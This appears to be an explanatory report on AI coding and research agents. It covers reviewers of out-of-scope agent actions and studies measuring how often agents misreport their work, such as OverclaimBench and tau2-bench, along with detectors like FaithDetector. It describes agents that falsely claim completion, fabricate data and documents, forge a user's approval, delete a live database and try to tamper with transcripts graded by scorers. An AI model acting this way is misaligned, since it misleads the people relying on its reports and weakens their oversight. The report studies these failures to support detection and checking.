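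Most of the errors came from missing instructions. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. When the researchers added the rule to the request, the reviewers' approval rate for these actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

The researchers then gave nine models the same information and compared their decisions. Without the rule, showing the models the tool outputs did not reduce approvals of out-of-scope actions, which went from 58% to 62%. With the rule, the outputs reduced approvals from 9% to 2%. A reviewer needs to know which objects the agent may change and which object the command will affect. For example, to decide whether an agent may cancel job 4821, the reviewer needs to know that the task covers only the user's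 own jobs and whether the user owns this one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs. This makes it harder for a malicious web page to influence the reviewer, but the reviewer also can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

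Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These rules came from the correct answers, though, so they were more complete than a busy user's instructions usually are. Grigorev also lost his database even though he had clearly told his agent to delete only the new resources.

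Automatic review is a reasonable default for routine work, where a human reviewer would approve nearly everything. For major changes to production, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

### When a review pays

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a change has a 0.5% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, so the expected loss is $1,000. A reviewer who catches 70% of such mistakes reduces the expected loss by $700, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $50, which leaves an expected gain of $650.

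How much a review saves depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $136. One who catches 5%, the rate after 50 prompts, saves $50, which only covers the cost of the review. A team therefore gains more from a few careful reviews than from many quick ones.

The other checks in place also matter. If an automatic reviewer has already caught 89% of the mistakes, the remaining expected loss is $110. A person who catches 70% of the rest saves $77, or less if the two tend to miss the same mistakes. The half-hour review is then only just worthwhile.

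For a routine edit with a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 loss, the same reviewer would save 35 cents on average. A review can be worth more than the average loss it prevents. If a $200,000 loss would bankrupt the company, its owner has good reason to pay more than $700 to reduce the risk.

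## How often and why agents report work they did not do

Checks on a change protect the system, but the person who delegated the work often sees only the agent's final message, which can be false even when the agent has damaged nothing. In a false success, the agent says a task is complete when the system state shows that it is not. The agent whose start-up code failed to create the missing database tables reported a false success, apparently in good faith, since it had written the code. In an overclaim, the agent reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file it never opened, even if the file contained nothing of interest.

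### Cases that users and researchers caught

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had fabricated data, deleted his live database and wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. According to Fortune, after the data was recovered, Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer about the rollback or had not known that recovery was possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and build a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit damage, but none tests whether the agent's statements are true. Lemkin concluded that he should have challenged the agent.

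The false statement about the rollback concerned what Replit's service could do, whereas in the configuration file case the agent made a false statement about its own work. The developer, who was using Claude Sonnet 4.5, filed the complaint on 30 September 2025. Al Hasan and Biswas quote the developer as saying that the agent also declared the work "completed" and pushed its code before anyone had verified it.

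Of the 547 confirmed incidents, 86 involved a claim of work with no evidence behind it, 53 involved forged evidence, and 50 involved "false assurance", in which an agent confidently presents flawed or unchecked work as sound. For example, one agent called its code ready for production although it contained 16 serious security holes. An incident can belong to more than one of these categories.

Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent delivered a full report and said all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but later experiments found the same pattern many times.

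AI systems that carry out research have also misreported their work. In May 2026 *Science* covered a talk by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, writing that such tools can "stealthily violate norms of research integrity" (article opening reproduced in Library Learning Space, 2026). The underlying results come from an earlier paper, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results.

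The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. In the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the correct answers, so even a method that applied the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers.

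Neither system did that, but their code showed that both sometimes used partial or invented datasets without disclosing it in their papers. In one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset and reported an accuracy of 71% against a ceiling of 70%. In another, it generated a synthetic dataset. Neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented datasets in five runs, and its papers sometimes left this out.

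These papers misled their readers, but the system may not have invented the data to improve its results. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log for using a synthetic dataset was faster training or prototyping, and the accuracy in that run was 66%, below the ceiling. The omission was hard to detect from the paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% with the logs and code as well.

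These cases don't show how common misleading reports are. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes they identified in coding sessions, but they only included episodes in which a developer had objected to something. To estimate a rate, researchers have to set the tasks themselves and compare every report with its transcript.

### Reviews that leave files unread

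Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this with a test called OverclaimBench. It contains five tasks, each of which asks an agent to review a collection of files:

- turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next period of work
- check a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off
- audit the security of a billing service
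- review a Terraform configuration
- decide whether a payments service is ready for release.

Every task was feasible. The tools worked, and each collection fitted within the context of every model in the study. The instructions did not encourage cheating and included a request for the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

The researchers tested twelve models. Eight ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and the other four, which have publicly available weights, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

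The measure of coverage was lenient. A file counted as "touched" if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's context, so an agent could get credit for a 400-line file after seeing one such line. Lines printed by a search counted, as did reading by subagents, but listing the file's name did not.

A program used the transcripts to measure how much each review covered. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the agent's final message and saved report, and classified whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two categories "misleading".

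| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
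| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| All runs | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. That amounts to 622 misleading reports, in more than half of all runs. Grok-4.6 seldom falsely claimed that its review was complete, but it usually failed to mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always addressed its coverage but was often wrong about it. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker models from the same developer.

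In 17.8% of the review runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. The figure of 67.9% excludes these runs, so it understates how often agents skipped material.

To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to identify each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all of those lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. They usually missed defects because they had not read the necessary text, rather than because they could not recognise the problem.

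Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, perhaps because some of them had read very little, but their users could tell from the report that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the work among subagents would help. In 1,200 further runs with six of the Claude and GPT models, they required delegation in half and prohibited it in the other half. Delegation raised the share of reviews that touched every file in both model families, though not significantly for GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, agents falsely reported 50.3% as complete. Including those where the agent did not mention the gap, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

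With delegation, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. This does not prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews, and the agent may have been most careless in those that remained. The main agent may also have known less about what was missing, since it relied on its subagents' summaries.

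The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to all agent work. The researchers used large collections with evidence spread across many files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. But people most want an agent's help with large collections, because they can easily read a few short files themselves.

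### Broken tools and missing files

In an earlier experiment, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, then made them impossible to complete by disabling a tool or withholding information that the agent needed. An honest agent could only report the problem. The table gives the average results for the eleven models they tested.

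| Obstacle | Misleading response | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | The agent answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the necessary information | The agent answers without saying so | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable | The agent silently uses the other file | 53.6% |
| The agent must download a document and then do a second task, but has no download tool | It does not report the failed download | 72.0% |
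| | It makes up the document and saves it | 22.3% |
| The same, but the document does not exist | It does not report the failure | 60.7% |
| | It makes up the document and saves it | 45.0% |

The researchers measured how often agents failed to report the problem (the "non-failure rate"), silently used the wrong file (the "decoy fallback rate") and invented a document (the "file fabrication rate"). A fourth measure, the "hallucinated-answer rate", covers second tasks that depended on the missing document. It averaged above 90% in both download settings, so agents that did not report the missing document nearly always made up an answer too.

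Guo and colleagues scored generously, counting an agent as honest if it wrote a substitute document but hinted anywhere that the document was synthetic. However, they used GPT-5 to judge all the responses, including its own.

GPT-5's results also show that an improvement can be narrow. GPT-5 always reported the problem when the document did not exist, but it failed to do so in 72.5% of cases when the document existed and the agent had no way to download it. Guo and colleagues attribute the first result to OpenAI's training against deception. If they are right, the training did not carry over reliably to a nearly identical task.

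Newer models do better on at least one similar test. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models were given tasks that would normally require a web search, but their search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so users may see lower rates. The test covered only a missing tool, and Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra, so nobody has shown that Astra is as reliable at reporting when it has not opened a file that was available.

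### What developers measure

OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the company's tests of the new model, includes a test of "coding deception". This covers false statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification and work supposedly continuing in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke them, so neither model's rate would apply to ordinary use.

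Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes a measure called "lying about its own work". A second model flags training episodes in which the final report contradicts what the model being trained did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another's behaviour and a third scored it. In these sessions, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. Anthropic notes that the sessions have limited coverage of very long runs and teams of agents, where users have the most trouble checking a report.

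In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of runs. That result is very different from these figures partly because Anthropic's training measure flags only clear-cut contradictions and covers all kinds of work, much of it probably easier to finish than a long review.

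The kind of failure probably matters too. A failed test leaves an error message in the context, and the model only has to repeat it. An unread file leaves no such message, so the agent has to compare the files it received with the files it opened to discover the gap. If this explanation is right, developers have made faster progress on reporting visible failures than on noticing omitted work.

### Proposed causes

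Many researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. A model in training makes many attempts at a task, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them. If the grader sees only a convincing summary, it may give the same score to an agent that did the work and one that did not. An honest report of partial work may score lower than a false claim to have finished.

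Smyth and colleagues describe a second way in which training could produce the same result. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, the grader never has to distinguish finished work from a claim of finished work, and the model may learn only to make the claim. Users would see this when they assign something tedious and the model reports it finished without doing it. OverclaimBench can't distinguish between the two explanations. The remedy is to give graders the transcript if they can't recognise unfinished work, but to make the training tasks harder if they are too easy.

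Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, made false claims about its actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have been too weak, or it may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible but not that they stopped early.

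Luo and colleagues directly observed two AI research systems selecting for apparent success. Both systems run several experiments and use an automatic score to choose which to report. The researchers took five experiments ranked from best to worst in development and reversed their test results, so that the lowest-ranked experiment had the best test result. Both systems tended to choose experiments with strong test results even when the other evidence was weak. This selection happened during use rather than training, but it shows how a process that rewards good-looking results can produce a misleading paper without any plan to mislead.

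Cost may explain why agents skip work, though not why they report it as done. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to prefer longer answers, which are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise. If developers push too far, the models do less than users asked. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the agent had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

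#### Pressure to produce an answer

An agent may also mislead because the request does not seem to allow for failure. Guo and colleagues tested this on three of the models with the highest rates by removing the second task from the download tasks, so that the agent had only the download to report on. The share of unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 90% to 76% for Kimi K2, but only from 62.5% to 60% for GLM-4.5. The models invented documents no less often. A second task therefore seems to distract some agents from reporting a failure, but it does not explain why they invent documents.

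An agent can also produce a misleading report because its user hopes for a particular result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff compare two versions of a product. Staff wanted positive results, and in several sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Every number in the resulting report could be correct even though the conclusion was wrong.

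Agents that write research reports face a similar demand for a definite answer. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes how the AI team at phone maker Oppo analyzed about 1,000 such reports. Invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors. One system wrote that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although that information was probably not public.

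When Guo and colleagues told the agents not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly, the share of misleading responses fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM. A user can add such an instruction in a sentence, but the remaining rates are so high that users still need to check the agents' work.

#### Strict output formats

Many of the tasks with an unreadable or inadequate file required an answer in a particular form, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. The drops were large and only the instructions changed, so the required format probably caused much of the difference.

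The company with the product experiments had the opposite experience. Its agent normally fills in a template and cites a stored result, and ordinary software checks the output. When the company connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, with no template and nothing to cite, a language model graded its answers as noticeably less correct.

The two results are compatible because the formats constrained the agent differently. A multiple-choice question with no option for "I could not open the file" forces the agent to either break the format or ignore the failure. A template that requires a stored result makes an unsupported claim harder to submit. A team that needs structured output can keep the structure and add fields for the evidence and for anything the agent could not do. Neither study tested this combination, but it follows from their findings.

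#### Lost context and missing checks

During a long task, an agent may forget that a step failed or that it never reached the last twenty files. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have agents carry out a research idea, three of which failed. The recurring problems included loss of memory and context, and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failures. Lost context plausibly causes some misleading reports, but it can't be the main explanation for those in OverclaimBench, where the files fitted within every model's context.

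Weak self-checking fits those results better. An agent could find what it had missed by listing the files in the folder and comparing the list with its tool calls. Anthropic found the same weakness in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the company's account of 886 internal sessions, in which Claude Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

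Guo and colleagues add that an agent often learns of a failure only from a short line of text, such as "file not found", with no instruction about what to do next. The agent may treat the failure as a minor obstacle and continue. A harness could make such failures harder to ignore by listing every failed tool call again just before the agent writes its report.

These causes can work together. An agent can stop early because long work takes a lot of computation, fail to check what it skipped, and then write the kind of summary that graders have rewarded. The experiments with formats and instructions show that the request itself affects false reporting. Training plausibly contributes too, but this is less certain because only the developers can retrain these models with a different grader and compare the results.

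### Whether "deception" is the right word

A false report is deception only if the agent knew the truth and meant to mislead. There is sometimes strong evidence that it knew. In one of Guo and colleagues' transcripts, the agent searched for a drug dose, got the result "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The search result was in the agent's context, but a model does not use everything in its context equally, so this does not prove that the result influenced what the agent wrote.

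It is harder to establish whether an agent misreports on purpose. Researchers could test this by varying whether a false report is rewarded, or whether the reader can check it, and seeing if the agent's honesty changes. A merely careless agent should make the same mistakes in either case. Smyth and colleagues did not vary these conditions. Guo and colleagues' instruction to report problems does not distinguish carelessness from deception, because it would help a careless agent as well as a deceptive one.

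Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal patterns associated with concealment were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic's September card also mentions "knowing fabrication" among the results of such analyses. This is better evidence than a confession because the model does not write it for a reader. But people still have to interpret the patterns, and the findings on Mythos Preview concern rule-breaking in general, not unread files.

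Forged evidence suggests intent more strongly than a false summary does. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job and made up a quotation from the user granting it. The model had earlier mentioned deleting the job to free computing power for its experiment. Smyth and colleagues cite a more extensive case from METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, and agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts.

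Other fabrications seem to serve no purpose. Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. The model once claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic describes this as erratic behaviour. Its automated monitoring of internal use found no case of long-term strategic deception, and fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses involved getting around a restriction.

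Because intent is so hard to establish, several researchers define the failure without it. For Smyth and colleagues, it is enough that the agent's record contradicts its report. Guo and colleagues use a formula. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of the run and R the final report, and let Φ equal 1 if a source indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. "Upward deception" occurs when

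Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

The formula applies when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. It does not measure what the agent knew or wanted, so it would also apply to an agent that misread an error message in good faith. Guo and colleagues still use the word "deception", which can lead readers to assume more than the formula measures.

Such definitions let different people reach the same verdict from the same transcript, but they put a careless omission and a forged approval in one category. Anthropic partly avoids this by scoring "false completion claims" separately from "user deception", which it defines as intentional.

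If an agent leaves 69 files unopened, those files still need a review, whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more when the user decides what to trust as evidence. A careless agent's test logs are probably genuine even when its summary is wrong, and it may answer honestly if asked which files it did not open. An agent that hides its failures could forge the logs and give another false answer. A user who cannot tell which kind of agent they are using should rely on evidence that the agent could not have written or changed.

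## Checking a report of finished work

A report of finished work often mixes true claims with false ones, so a single verdict on the whole report does not show what is left to do. It is more useful to check the claims one at a time:

1. Split the report into claims that evidence could confirm or contradict. "I fixed the login error and deployed the new version" contains two.
2. For each claim, look for evidence about the right object, in the right version and under the right conditions.
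3. If a claim concerns the state of the system, inspect that state without relying on the agent's output.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported claim is a check that somebody still has to make.

The third step is a read-after-write check made by the person who receives the report, not by the agent.

The missing-tables case from Yang and colleagues illustrates the procedure. The agent told the user that its start-up code "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. That statement depends on several claims.

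| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added calls that set up the tables | The diff | Supported |
| The calls run before the first query | The order of events in the start-up log | Unsupported until somebody looks |
| The calls create the tables | A list of the database's tables after a restart | Contradicted, because the routine discarded every instruction |
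| The errors have stopped | The server's log after a restart | Contradicted, because the same errors came back |

Someone who read only the diff would have seen a real edit with a sensible purpose and could easily have missed the bug. Listing the tables takes one command, and even someone who cannot read the code can see the failure from the result.

The second step is easy to get wrong because genuine evidence can concern something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a particular pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the agent had uploaded the work to a different copy of the project, so the pull request had not changed. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after uploading a fix, but the health check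 had tested the previous version, which was still running. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would use it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung in the real program.

### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

These cases come from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the transcript and could classify 339.

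| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes to a web page were in place, but two of its controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without a test that isolated it |
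| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. They describe errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so errors that nobody noticed may be distributed differently.

To find out how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers examined 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. One researcher compared each report with the transcript and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not judge every claim from the transcripts.

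An unfaithful claim can be as small as a wrong count, so the 37% figure is not the share of tasks that failed. The rate is lower than in OverclaimBench, where more than half of the reports were misleading, but that test used unusually demanding reviews. The developers in SWE-chat had all agreed to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

Correcting an unfaithful claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's responses. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the false report.

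### Why passing tests can leave a claim unproved

Agents often cite passing tests as proof that they have finished. A test provides evidence only about the behaviour it exercises, and it may pass for a reason unrelated to the agent's claim.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and a "flush" sends it at once. The task was to repair a `flush()` command that had no effect. A Qwen model instead changed the `write()` command so that every write also caused a flush, and `flush()` itself still had no effect.

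The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and then checks whether any flush has occurred. With the model's change, each of the two writes caused a flush, so the test passed. Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling `flush()`, and the change failed. The change also caused a crash with outputs that accept writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

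The agent had not written or altered this test. The test failed on the original code and passed after the change, which is normally a good sign. But a correct repair produced the same results, so they could not distinguish the agent's change from a correct one. To support the claim that `flush()` works, a test has to show that calling `flush()` causes the flush.

Tests that the agent writes for its own work can also repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a user asks for free delivery on orders of $100 or more, and the agent reads this as more than $100. It will probably write that rule into both the code and the test, and the test will pass.

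*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' own tests predict success. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, each stage extending their earlier code, and the researchers checked every stage with tests that the agents never saw. The agent's own last test passed in 73.8% of stages. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the agent's last test had failed. A passing self-test was therefore only weak evidence of success. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, the success rate after a passing self-test was only 24.5%, partly because agents seldom retested their earlier work.

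Broader checks helped only modestly. When the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. The failures were not due to unfair hidden tests. In a sample of 60 cases where the agent's checks covered every requirement but missed an error, the first expectation the code failed to meet was always stated in the instructions or followed from them or from the existing code.

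Failing tests also had little influence. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had confirmed this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

In larger projects, agent-written tests can fail to reveal that whole features are missing. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program that passed all of its agent-written tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on more realistic software exposed several missing features, which took about another week to fix. Another agent-written program accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect.

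Tests are better evidence when somebody other than the agent wrote them from the original request, and when the agent could not change them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment in which some agents deleted tests that contradicted their instructions. A reviewer should therefore check the diff for changes to test files as well as to the program. Using the finished feature once, as its users would, can also expose errors that all the tests share.

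### Using a model to compare claims with the transcript

Few people have time to check every claim in a report, so researchers have tried giving the job to another model. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The system receives a report and the transcript of the work it describes, picks out the claims that can be checked, and looks for each type of error the researchers had defined. For every claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason. The researchers compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

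The evaluation covered 2,356 claims, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, was 90.93%. Its recall, the share of unfaithful claims that it catches, was 86.98%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for recognising unfaithful claims and 97.21% for recognising faithful ones. The headline figure of 93.06%, called macro-F1, is the average of the two. The baseline's macro-F1 was 80.42%.

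In one report, the agent described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

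The test shows that a model can do this job well when the transcript contains the answer, but not how much of the gain came from the categories and how much from going through the claims one by one. The same team wrote the categories and labelled the claims, so the detector may miss some of the same errors the researchers missed.

### Judging whether the whole task succeeded

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reached a far less favourable conclusion about using models as checkers. The study examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled requests from simulated customers. A program that compares each run's final database with the correct one found 1,730 failures.

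Agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. The share was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Advani hypothesizes that the share was lower because these customers could object to a false claim before the conversation ended. But telecom was the only area where the customer could check, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other ways.

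A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated personal apps for email, payments and music. Some of the agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The models here were much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

#### What the judges and classifiers scored

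Advani used five models as LLM judges. Each read a run, decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. Advani used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

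For example, suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a false success with a real one. The false success has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

No judge scored above 0.64 on the customer-service runs, whatever instructions it received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judge the official description of the correct outcome did not help. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as considerably more complete than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of the actual outcome.

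Advani also trained simple classifiers, which count words and word pairs and learn from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. One of them reached 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. On AppWorld, where the classifier used the sequence of requests to the apps instead of words, it reached 0.95. A typical warning sign was an agent reading data many times, changing nothing and then declaring success.

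The AppWorld figure needs careful interpretation because that test contained no successful runs. The classifier separated false claims of success from admitted failures, but a user who reads that a task is complete needs to know whether that claim is true. The comparison with the judges, who scored at most 0.54 there, is also unfair. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" for all 200 runs. A perfect judge that answered "no" with equal confidence every time would have scored 0.5.

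The customer-service labels have limits too. A program assigned them by searching the closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" and admissions such as "I cannot". About a fifth of the failures fitted neither label clearly. A person agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200, but the sample left out the unclear cases. The program also did not check which statement was false. If an agent cancelled a booking correctly but refunded the wrong amount, "your booking has been cancelled" would be true, but the program would still label the run a false success.

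To test whether the classifiers had only learned the phrases used for labelling, Advani removed the closing messages from the training text. The AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924, in an easier version of the test. But a classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa, with an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised one classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company would therefore need labelled reports from its own work.

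Advani reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. These figures are not comparable. The published precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's sample could catch at most 22% of its false successes.

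### Why the two studies disagree

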